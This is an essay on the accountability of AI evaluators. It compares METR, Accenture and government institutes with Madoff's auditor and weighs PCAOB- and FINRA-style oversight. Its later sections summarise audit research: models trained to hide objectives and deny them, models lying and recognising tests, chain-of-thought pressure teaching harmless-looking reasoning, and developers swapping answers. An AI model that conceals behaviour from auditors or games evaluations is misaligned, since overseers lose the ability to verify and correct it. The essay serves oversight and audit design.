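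Published safety policies don't show which developers refuse access to outside evaluators either, because a policy is the company's own account of what it will do. METR keeps a list of such policies from AI companies, including Microsoft, xAI and the Emirati firm G42. To find out which developers refuse, an outsider would need to know who asked each company for access, what they asked for and how the company answered. Evaluators and developers don't routinely publish this, so the companies known to have refused something may simply be the ones that deal with evaluators most.

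### The reasons developers give

Anthropic says it does not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. For the November redactions, it said more specifically that the information could accelerate other AI developers.

A critic of secrecy gives some support to the fear that disclosure helps rivals. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues for publishing much more evidence about risk in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She says that AI companies learn about one another's work mainly from public documents, because social and legal obstacles make it hard to share details privately. Researchers have told her that they study other companies' papers and risk reports for practical ideas. She welcomes this when the ideas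 concern safety, but rivals would presumably read a published training method just as closely.

Confidential disclosure avoids that problem only if evaluators don't leak what they learn to rivals, and METR has worked with at least five competing developers. The people who spoke to Reuters described a fear of such leaks, which is not evidence that any evaluator has leaked anything.

Outsiders might also break into an evaluator's systems. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers had stolen an API key, a credential that lets software use a model, and spent a substantial amount of METR's credits on public models. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. After investigating with security consultants, METR believed neither incident had exposed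 sensitive information, but it considered both near misses and increased its spending on security.

These incidents show that attackers target evaluators and that METR had left at least one weak point. The incidents give a developer a fair reason to insist that evaluators work on the developer's computers and in its offices, as Anthropic now does with METR, but a weaker reason to refuse access altogether.

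The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold some details. When METR finds a hole in a company's monitoring, for example, a full description could help someone exploit it. But this reason weakens once the company has fixed the hole, and it doesn't apply to everything developers withhold. When Anthropic explained the November redactions, it mentioned other developers but not misuse.

The worry about accelerating others is partly a safety argument. Amodei has called on the industry to "pace the frontier", and Anthropic supports a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. A company that wants AI to develop more slowly has a reason to keep secret whatever is speeding up development, even if it makes no money from the secret. But Anthropic also competes with other developers, and the redaction that slows them down also protects its lead, so an outsider can't tell from the redaction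 which motive mattered more.

The answer to the Commons committee doesn't separate the two motives either. The committee doesn't build AI, so showing it the material would have helped rivals only if somebody leaked it. Anthropic may have thought a leak likely. White gave the sensitivity of the information as the reason but did not explain how showing it to the committee would have put it at risk.

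### The case for publishing the evidence

Cotra thinks much of the talk about auditing AI companies is premature. An auditor needs a definite claim to check, and in her view the companies' claims about the risk of people losing control of AI systems are too general to prove or disprove. Nobody has settled how to measure that risk. She would rather have outside investigators form their own hypotheses, gather evidence and publish as much of it as they can, as scientists do.

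Publication would let developers copy safety practices from one another in enough detail to find out whether they work. It would also bring in scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe but have much less to gain from moving fast than company employees do. Cotra expects them to balance speed and safety differently.

Her remaining argument is that if an evaluator visits a company and returns with only a verdict, the public can't tell whether the investigation was thorough or the evaluator was too friendly. If readers could see the evidence, they would still have to trust that the evaluator wasn't lying about what it saw, but they would not also have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

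This standard is demanding for METR as well as for the companies, and Cotra accepts that METR won't always meet it. Evaluators have limited time, and developers will redact some of their intellectual property. METR's report on the OpenAI incident described its methods but left out its prompts and code. Cotra still thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could.

Her essay appeared in September. Readers of METR's November assessment could not do the same, because they had the conclusion and some of the data but not most of the evidence that had persuaded METR. Publishing all of that evidence might well have helped Anthropic's rivals, and Cotra's argument doesn't remove that drawback. The argument applies more easily to statements that reveal no method, such as the admission in Anthropic's private August report that the speed-up might exceed a factor of two.

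Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions in November but was willing to accept them if Anthropic would not have allowed the investigation otherwise. He also suggested that Congress should want the full report and subpoena Anthropic for it.

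## Who vouches: Madoff's accountant and the evaluators of AI developers

When a developer shows its evidence only to an evaluator, everyone else has to rely on the evaluator's word. Madoff's clients similarly couldn't inspect his records and had to rely on his auditor, David Friehling, who certified the firm's financial statements every year. Friehling had done almost none of the work his certificate described, and nobody with the power to inspect an auditor ever looked at his files.

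### One accountant in New City

Friehling's firm, Friehling & Horowitz, worked from a 13-by-18-foot office in New City, north of New York City. Aksia, a company that advises hedge fund investors, looked into the firm while researching Madoff's feeder funds. It found that the firm consisted of Friehling, a secretary, and a 78-year-old partner who lived in Florida. Aksia advised its clients not to invest in the funds.

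From 1991 to 2008 Friehling signed the audit reports that accompanied the firm's annual statements. He declared that he was independent of Madoff, had followed accepted auditing standards, and had found no serious weakness in the firm's controls over customers' assets, but he had never confirmed that the customers' securities existed. The SEC sued him in March 2009, alleging that he had done only perfunctory checks on a few accounts and had kept no proper record of what he found.

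The most important step Madoff's accountant skipped was confirming that the shares existed. The firm claimed to hold shares for thousands of clients, so an auditor would normally pick a sample and check it with DTC, which records firms' shareholdings. When consultants checked a sample in 2009, they found less than 1 percent of the shares. An honest audit would also have had to count what the firm owed its clients, and would have shown that the firm was insolvent, because it owed tens of billions of dollars it didn't have.

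Prosecutors said Madoff paid Friehling between $12,000 and $14,500 a month from 2004 to 2007, or at most $174,000 a year. That was about a thousandth of 1 percent of the $17.1 billion Madoff told the SEC he managed. Friehling and his family also had accounts with Madoff and had withdrawn millions of dollars from them. An auditor who has money invested with a client isn't independent, because exposing a fraud would wipe out his own savings.

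Friehling pleaded guilty in November 2009 to nine charges, including securities fraud and filing false reports with the SEC. He told the court that he hadn't known about the Ponzi scheme and that he had trusted Madoff with his own family's money. He later cooperated with prosecutors and testified against former Madoff employees. In 2015 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention and no time in prison.

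If Madoff's accountant was telling the truth when he said he didn't know about the fraud, Madoff needed only a licensed accountant who would sign without checking, not an accomplice. Clients therefore needed to ask whether the auditor had checked the accounts as well as whether he was honest, because an honest auditor who checks nothing protects them no better than a crooked one.

Other accountants had lent Madoff credibility before this. Klock describes how two Florida accountants, Frank Avellino and Michael Bienes, raised $440 million from the public by promising returns of 13.5 to 20 percent without risk. They told investors only that a broker managed the money, without naming Madoff. Their company was the one the SEC shut down in 1992. The SEC fined each man $50,000 and the business $250,000, a total of less than a tenth of 1 percent of what they had raised.

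### How Friehling avoided inspection

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) required member firms that performed audits to have another accounting firm review a sample of their work every three years. Friehling told the AICPA in writing, year after year, that he didn't perform audits, so it never asked for a review. New York didn't then require one for his licence.

His claim to the AICPA that he had done no audits was easy to disprove, because the SEC had a signed audit report from him for every year in which he made it. But the AICPA relied on firms to describe their own work. Its reviews also had a weakness, since the firm under review chose and paid its reviewer.

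The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) didn't inspect him either. Congress created the board in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to register and inspect the auditors of companies that sell shares to the public. Madoff's firm was privately owned. The law that created the board also required brokers' auditors to register, but the SEC exempted the auditors of private brokers until after the fraud had collapsed. Registration wouldn't have led to an inspection anyway, because the board had no power to inspect audits of brokers.

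Much larger firms audited the feeder funds. Members of the PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) network audited Fairfield Sentry, and KPMG audited funds run by Tremont, another large feeder. They had to give an opinion on each fund's accounts, which consisted almost entirely of claims on Madoff. An auditor usually confirms a fund's holdings by writing to the custodian, but the custodian was Madoff, so the auditors were asking him to confirm what he had reported himself. They had no right to see the records of Madoff's firm at DTC, and Friehling's certificate suggested that he had already checked them.

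An investor in Fairfield Sentry therefore saw one of the best-known names in accounting on the fund's statements. Brown and colleagues found that funds with one of the four largest auditors were less likely to have had legal or regulatory problems, so it was reasonable to look for such a name. But none of the firms that audited the feeder funds had been hired to check the work of Madoff's accountant, and their opinions all depended on it.

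The courts didn't settle how much more the feeder funds' auditors should have done. In 2012 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of investors' claims against KPMG over the Tremont funds. PwC paid $55 million in 2016 to settle with Fairfield investors, without admitting wrongdoing.

### What regulators changed afterwards

In December 2009 the SEC tightened its custody rule, which covers investment advisers who control their clients' assets. Many of these advisers must now have an independent accountant verify the assets once a year, on a date the accountant chooses and doesn't announce in advance. The adviser must also have good reason to believe that the custodian sends statements directly to clients, so that a dishonest manager can't write them.

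The rule is stricter for advisers who, like Madoff, act as their own custodian or use a related company. Their accountant must belong to a firm that the PCAOB registers and regularly inspects. They also need a yearly report on their controls, for which the accountant compares the adviser's records with those of an unrelated custodian such as DTC. Nobody made this comparison for Madoff. The SEC did not ban advisers from holding their clients' assets themselves.

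The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 closed the other gap by giving the PCAOB authority over the auditors of all brokers, including private ones. The board began inspecting them in 2011. For its first report, in 2012, it examined parts of 23 audits by 10 firms and found deficiencies in all 23. Some auditors had helped prepare the financial statements they were supposed to check. For several years afterwards, the board continued to find deficiencies in most of the audits it inspected.

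A deficiency means the auditor did too little work to support the opinion, but the broker's accounts may still have been accurate. The board also didn't pick a random sample, so nobody can conclude that every broker's audit was defective. Still, the results make Friehling's failure to do the work look less unusual. While no one inspected this part of the profession, a good deal of poor auditing went unnoticed, and most of it presumably concealed no fraud.

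An inspector could have caught Friehling without understanding split-strike conversion, by looking in his file on customers' securities and finding no confirmation from DTC.

### Who chooses and pays an AI evaluator

| Who vouches | Who selects them | Who pays | Ties to the firm they examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friehling | Madoff | Madoff | Family savings invested with Madoff |
| METR | The developer agrees to each project | Donors | Free use of developers' models, social ties, a need for future access |
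| Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic | A very large customer for Anthropic's coding tool |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | The government, with the developer's consent | Taxpayers | A government that wants AI companies to invest |

METR comes closest to financial independence. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it does accept what it calls significant free tokens, meaning free use of the developers' models. Its supporters include charitable foundations, wealthy individuals and the AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. METR doesn't seem to be short of money, as it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

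Access is harder to replace. If a company stopped giving METR free use of its public models, donors could pay for it, but they could not buy access to an unreleased model or the company's internal records. In its report on four companies in early 2026, METR acknowledged that its work depends on strong relationships with developers and that this had affected its judgement calls. It had been fairly reluctant to contest redactions, had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither firmly supported nor central to its conclusions, and had avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

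Some of that is ordinary caution, since a careful evaluator should leave out claims it can't defend. But METR set its standard partly with the relationship in mind, and only METR knows which claims narrowly missed it. METR deserves some credit for admitting this, since Friehling's clients got only a certificate of independence.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, and the two organisations are too close. On the last point, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR might not meet that standard.

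The evidence for close ties is good, because it comes from METR. It is less clear whether the ties have softened METR's findings. Gyges was writing in September, and in November METR published its view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold by July, which Anthropic's public report had not conceded. The argument about withdrawal is stronger, and it holds even if METR behaves well, because METR sees only what a developer agrees to show it, whereas the SEC could have insisted on seeing Madoff's books.

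Accenture, a consulting company, has plainer conflicts of interest. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work of attacking Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly because the pooled or government funding it says would be better does not exist yet. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

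A billion dollars over five years is $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3 percent of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. The company as a whole could afford to lose the work. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, also well under 1 percent of its revenue, but Enron was very important to the partners who handled its account. Similarly, the people at Faculty who evaluate Claude may depend on Anthropic much more than Accenture does.

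In its own published criteria, Anthropic says evaluators should be expert in testing advanced models, including the ways a test can mislead, and shouldn't own shares in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture does not clearly meet the condition on dependence. Its programmers could switch to a rival's tool, but a damaging report on Claude would criticize software that Accenture uses heavily and helps its clients deploy.

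Government institutes avoid the problem of payment. Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute, so developers can't cut its budget. It has recruited senior staff from companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who bring expertise and some of the social ties that worry Gyges. But it has no legal power to demand a model, so its testing also depends on consent. The White House's intervention in September showed that another government can interrupt that testing.

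Governments also have interests of their own. In February 2025 the British government signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its AI in public services, so it was seeking to work with a company whose models it also tested. In September 2025 the American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a critical evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reporting that its models lagged American ones in performance and security. The findings may well be right, but the centre didn't need DeepSeek's permission, because the company had released its models' weights, and the American government had no reason to go easy on a Chinese rival. A critical report on an American company that the government relies on would be a harder test of the centre's independence.

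The AI Security Institute also helps fund METR and works with it, and all these evaluators get much of their evidence from the developers. Two favourable reports on one model are weaker evidence than they appear if both rely on the same internal figures, just as PwC's opinion on Fairfield Sentry added little to Madoff's own paperwork.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives good evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran it with the state's environmental regulator. Factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone repeat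 a sample of their measurements. The assigned auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also far easier than judging whether an AI model is safe. But under the old Gujarat system, the inspected business picked and paid its inspector. Anthropic has the same arrangement with Accenture, and Madoff had it with Friehling. No AI developer has an evaluator randomly assigned to it by someone else.

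### Whether an evaluator can report bad news

In practice METR can publish criticism. In May it criticised Anthropic's February risk report and released both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on what had changed between them. Readers can therefore see whether METR softened its criticism after Anthropic responded.

The arrangements were looser in 2025. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement for its review of Anthropic's first sabotage report, and Anthropic read the review before publication. METR understood informally that Anthropic would look only for leaks of confidential information, and Anthropic changed nothing. An earlier draft had listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. METR says Anthropic fixed many of the problems, which is what a good review should achieve, but this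 time readers got only the final list.

The same review shows how much an evaluator may have to take on trust. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. It then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched. Anthropic invited volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's answers. METR also received estimates of how much computing power had gone into different models, but couldn't verify them directly.

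One of the answers on the checklist turned out to be doubtful. Anthropic first said that it had put a negligible amount of training pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to write harmless-looking reasoning while it does something else. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. This looks like a misunderstanding inside the company, and it came to light because Anthropic checked when METR asked. A company that wanted to deceive METR could have repeated its first answer.

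When METR announced the review, it said it had assumed good faith for many claims and warned that its current practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". No auditor of Madoff's gave clients such a warning. Given the weakness METR describes, its favourable conclusion should carry little weight with a reader who worries mainly about fraud, but much more with one who trusts Anthropic's honesty but not its thoroughness.

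By early 2026 METR had won the right to publish its report on four companies without their approval. It had also allowed each company to leave the project silently at any time before approving the use of its non-public evidence. METR says, partly for this reason, that the pilot wasn't designed to hold companies robustly to account. If six companies had joined and the two with the most alarming results had left, the public would have read the same kind of report about the remaining four without knowing that the other two had taken part. Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers can't rule it out.

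The six METR staff who now work inside Anthropic have better terms. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions. It can, however, require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Accenture's freedom to publish is less clear. When Anthropic announced the partnership, it said there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. Accenture has no record of public criticism of an AI developer that would show how it behaves when a paying client objects.

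### Who checks the evaluators

Nobody inspects an AI evaluator's files the way the PCAOB inspects an auditor's. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it can't remove. Outside critics can read those reports and argue with them, as Gyges did, but they can't see interview notes or find out which tests an evaluator planned and then dropped. If an evaluator claimed to have run 200 tests but had run only 20, the developer might notice, but it would have little reason to complain about a favourable report.

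The AICPA had standards by which one accountant could judge another's work, but the risk of losing control of AI has no settled measure, as Cotra notes. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. An inspector could confirm from an evaluator's file that the tests had been run, but scientists would still disagree about whether they were the right tests.

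Expertise is therefore difficult to certify. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said evaluators need relevant skills and tests that others can repeat, as well as access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, so she has an interest in how the field defines those skills.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The companies agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. Internal teams are to deal with the risks these assessments identify, and an independent committee of each company's board is to oversee the response.

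Anthropic, one of the companies that signed, had announced its partnership with Accenture 11 days earlier, before any standards for embedded evaluation existed. Other companies may also choose their auditors before anyone has settled on standards for judging the controls.

The accord also doesn't specify who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it doesn't define the qualifications an assessor needs, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could give a team of specialists three months inside the company. Another could pay a consultant, perhaps one who had helped write its procedures, to spend a week reading them. Both would have kept their promise, and a customer who heard only that each had passed an independent assessment couldn't tell the difference.

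Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance. Her article's proposed remedies include minimum qualifications, published methods and independent quality reviews, with accreditation where appropriate. Such rules would create work for firms like hers and might shut out a nonprofit such as METR, which didn't grow out of the accounting profession. But she accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each have skills the others lack, and she warns that an expensive process could exclude smaller developers.

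Her commercial interest is a reason to examine the remedies carefully, but the gap is real. Anthropic also says that embedded evaluation has no standards, and it would gain nothing obvious from stricter rules on whom it may hire. The accord would have allowed a developer to hire someone like Friehling, who held a licence, called himself independent and issued a report every year.

The accounting profession has started to write standards for part of the field. Desai mentions a joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. It combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. Quarterly testing makes sense when a model can change several times a year. But the AICPA accepted Friehling's word for 15 years that he did no audits, so someone will need to verify that the new certifiers do their work.

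### An overseer modelled on the PCAOB

One remedy would be a public body that registers AI auditors, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. Even before the science of AI evaluation is settled, its inspectors could compare the tests in an evaluator's report with the evaluator's records, ask who paid for the work, and check whether any of the evaluator's staff owned shares in the developer. They could also ask the developer's employees whether the interviews in the report took place. Friehling would have failed nearly all of these checks.

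The PCAOB's funding is also worth copying. Public companies and brokers must pay a fee to support it, so none of them can withhold the money because it dislikes an inspection. A similar levy on AI developers could fund the overseer and provide the pooled funding for evaluators that Anthropic says it would prefer. The overseer could then assign evaluators to companies, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

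The PCAOB is an imperfect model for overseeing AI evaluators. It judges audits against an extensive set of standards, while an AI overseer would have to write its own as the technology changed. The overseer would also need inspectors who understand advanced models, and many people who do work, or hope to work, for the developers and evaluators they would be inspecting.

Confidential information has leaked from the PCAOB. KPMG hired some of the PCAOB's staff, who obtained lists of the KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect. KPMG used the lists to review those audits again before the inspectors arrived. Several people faced criminal charges in 2018, and KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019. AI developers would have a similar worry, since a training method could also leak from an overseer that could read evaluators' files. The overseer could reduce that risk by inspecting the files on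 the evaluator's premises and taking no copies.

Overseeing auditors also doesn't help when a developer refuses to be audited. The PCAOB works because the law already requires public companies and brokers to have audits. Under the White House accord, a developer could dismiss its auditor or abandon the commitment, and the overseer would have no audit file to inspect.

### A self-regulator modelled on FINRA

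The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) supervises American brokers directly. It is a private organisation funded by the industry, and brokers that deal with the public must normally belong to it. FINRA writes rules, examines its members and can expel them, and the SEC supervises FINRA. An AI version could send its own examiners into each developer, so the developer would not need to choose an auditor. It could match the industry's pay when hiring and update its rules faster than Congress could pass a law.

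FINRA and its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, examined Madoff's firm regularly for years and didn't find the fraud. In 2009 FINRA's board asked a special committee led by Charles Bowsher, a former head of the US government's audit office, to find out why. The committee stressed that FINRA had authority over Madoff's brokerage business but not over investment advice, which is how he presented the fraudulent part of his business. It also found that examiners had come across several facts that, in hindsight, they should have pursued.

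FINRA's limited authority only partly excuses it, because the same firm claimed to hold the clients' shares, and custody of shares is a broker's business. The committee was also reviewing FINRA's failure to stop Allen Stanford, who ran a separate Ponzi scheme through certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua. FINRA had received warnings about Stanford from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005, and examiners had doubted whether the certificates fell within their authority. The committee recommended a dedicated fraud unit and asked Congress to extend FINRA's powers to investment advisers, which Congress has not done.

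A self-regulator for AI would need a wider remit from the start. If it could examine only the models that a company sells, a developer might truthfully say that its most capable system was for internal use and therefore outside that remit. METR took a better approach in its four-company report, assessing each company as a whole and including models that the public couldn't use.

A self-regulator for AI developers would also be easier for its members to influence, because few companies build the most capable models. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and most of them can't do much to influence it. Even so, Madoff had served on its predecessor's board of governors. If six AI developers, say, formed a self-regulator and shared the cost equally, each would supply a sixth of its budget, and a threat to leave would be serious unless the law made membership compulsory. They might also write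 rules that suited them and that a new competitor couldn't afford to follow.

A country could adopt both models, with a FINRA-style body examining the developers and a PCAOB-style body examining whoever vouches for them. If it can adopt only one, the PCAOB model seems the safer choice, because the developers wouldn't run it. That model would still need a law that makes the audits compulsory.

Klock puts less faith in regulators of any kind. He concluded from the SEC's record on Madoff that the agency couldn't protect investors without help from private lawsuits, and he wanted Congress to make it easier to sue people who assist a fraud, such as auditors. The threat of a large bill might make an auditor more careful, but it works best on firms that can pay. PwC could afford $55 million, but Friehling couldn't have covered a meaningful share of the $17.5 billion in losses.

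AI evaluators would also differ in their ability to pay damages. Accenture could pay a substantial sum, but a single large judgment could bankrupt METR. A nonprofit facing that risk might stop stating firm conclusions, or it might ask the developer to cover its legal costs, which would make it financially dependent on the company it was evaluating.

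## What an auditor can verify without being told the method

DTC's records could have exposed Madoff even though they contained nothing about how he supposedly chose his shares. No outside organisation keeps a comparable record of an AI developer's work. The developer usually stores its own model, runs most of its own tests and keeps the results. If it rents its computers, the cloud company could probably confirm how much computing power it used, but not which tests it ran. An auditor therefore has to check each claim another way, and some claims require far more access than others.

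### Which claims an outsider can check

Claims about what a model does are the easiest to check, and an auditor can check them without knowing anything about the training. If a developer says its model answers 90 percent of a public mathematics test correctly, an auditor with black-box access can give the model the same test and mark the answers. The auditor can check a refusal rate the same way, given the list of requests and the number of attempts.

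Other claims depend on how the developer made or tested the model. The same score of 90 percent could come from a model that is good at mathematics or from one that had the answers in its training data. A model that refuses every harmful request in a test may do so because it recognises the test. The developer may also have published the best of several scores.

| Claim | What an auditor needs | What could still go wrong |
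|---|---|---|
| The model scores 90 percent on a public test | Black-box access and the questions | The model may have memorised the answers |
| The model refuses 99 percent of harmful requests | Black-box access, the requests and the number of attempts | Other wordings may get through |
| Customers get the model that the auditor tested | A way to identify the model behind each answer | The developer may change the model's hidden instructions |
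| Nobody trained the model on the test | The training data | The developer may hand over incomplete data |
| The model doesn't behave better because it recognises tests | Its written reasoning, its internal activations and records of real use | It may recognise a test without showing any sign |
| The developer left out no worse result | Full test logs, staff interviews and computing records | Someone may have run a test without logging it |

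An auditor with only black-box access can still find clues about the last three claims. If a model scored 90 percent on the public test but 60 percent on 200 new questions of the same kind written by the auditor, the drop would be too large to blame on chance. The new questions might be harder, but the auditor could check that by giving both sets to other models. If those models did about equally well on both, the drop would be good evidence that the first model had memorised answers, although only the training data could show how it came to see them.

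### How much access an audit needs

Developers and auditors argue mostly about access to the model, but an auditor can also ask for more queries or more computing power. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three kinds of audit to find out how much access, queries and computing power each help. In every simulation, the auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained to do one auditing task.

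The researchers varied access in steps. At the lowest level, the probe received only the model's answer. It then also received the raw score or word probabilities behind that answer, and after that the hidden layers, which are the stages of computation between input and output, starting with the one nearest the output. They varied data by changing how many queries the probe could learn from, and computing power by changing the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, in the probe. They ran each combination 64 times.

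| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Probe parameters | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Data and computing power |
| Spotting manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access |
| Detecting lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 | Access to one hidden layer |

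A classifier sorts cases into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject. Its fairness gap is the difference between its average predictions for two groups. If it approves 70 percent of one group and 55 percent of the other, the gap is 0.15. A bigger probe reduced the average error in estimating this gap by 0.02 to 0.10, and with the larger probes, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, so an auditor who sees enough outputs has little need to look inside the model.

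In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer received the auditor's query, ran a different input through the model and reported that result. With a loan classifier, for example, the auditor might submit an application that the model would reject, and the developer would substitute a similar one that it would approve. The researchers picked substitutes that were hard to spot. They scored the probe by how often it rated a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

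A probe given only the classifier's answers scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the classifier's raw score raised this by 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output by another 0.06, and the one nearest the input by another 0.05, to about 0.69. The layer nearest the input probably helped because it still carried traces of the application the developer had actually used. Using more than about 100 queries per model improved the results little.

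The most important result for anyone worried about fraud is that, when the developer relays the answers, asking more questions may not reveal that the developer is swapping them. Nate's engineers allegedly exploited a similar weakness during demonstrations of its app.

For lie detection, the researchers used existing transcripts in which a language model had either answered honestly or lied as instructed. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with that one layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, while a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90. A probe with both the layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. A developer that objects to opening its whole model could perhaps offer only that layer without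 much reducing the audit's value, although scores for one of the four models, Mistral, kept rising with access to deeper layers.

With the most data and full access, the probes' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. In one new kind, a model changed its usual answer because the user seemed to intend harm, and the score on two of the models was no better than guessing. Adding more transcripts of the original kind of lie often made this worse. The probes may have learned to recognise a model that was following an instruction to lie, which wouldn't help an auditor with a model that lies for another reason.

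These audits were small and artificial. The classifiers had five inputs each and learned from synthetic data, and the probes learned from examples that the researchers had already labelled as honest or dishonest. A real auditor rarely has such labels. Some of the reported results are also the best of 64 runs, so a typical attempt would do worse. Goyal and colleagues did not test access to weights, training data or company documents, which developers guard most closely. A regulator can't use their numbers to decide how many layers to demand from a commercial model. The difference between the tasks is still convincing, because outputs are enough to measure a fairness gap, but a developer that controls the outputs can fake them.

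### Searching for hidden behaviour

An auditor may not know in advance what is wrong with a model. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. As Goyal and colleagues describe it, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, and a team with only black-box access did not. The result suggests that deeper access helps, but it doesn't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference.

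*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment with 56 models, each built with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained not to confess it. The auditor was an AI agent, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with each model and use one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work, it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

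With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The three best tools, all black-box, used a second AI model to write a wide variety of prompts and raised the success rate to between 51.6 and 58 percent. The most successful tool gave the audited model raw text to continue instead of a question in a chat. White-box tools helped on some models, raising the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on one group, but did little or nothing on others. One white-box tool, which altered the audited model's activations to make it more honest, reduced the agent's success rate to 22.3 percent.

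White-box access may still be useful. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often underused its tools or couldn't separate useful signals from noise, so a better investigator might get more out of the same access. The agent also had no training data, unlike the successful team in the earlier game. But the experiment shows that even when a developer grants deep access, an auditor can learn little from it.

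Black-box tools helped mostly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models that had learned from example conversations, the gains were modest, and the stronger form of training against confession largely eliminated them. A black-box audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has nothing to hide, if the model is good at hiding things.

A model is easier to audit when it writes down what it is doing. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar search for planted biases, in which the auditor could read each model's reasoning. Black-box audits succeeded much more often on models whose reasoning openly used the bias (a correlation of 0.79). An auditor who sees only the final answers would miss that evidence.

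### The four assurance levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels, which set out what a developer would have to reveal for an auditor to reach a given degree of confidence. They acknowledge that their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | What the developer reveals | Time and cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Several versions of one system with their written reasoning, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Deliberate concealment, and dangerous abilities that take skill to bring out |
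| 2. Moderate | Part of the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, some training data, computing records, past incidents and staff interviews | Months; $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs, skilled fraud and problems in areas outside the sample |
| 3. High | All models and training data, safety-related internal messages, and any system, decision or employee the auditor asks about | Several years; several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
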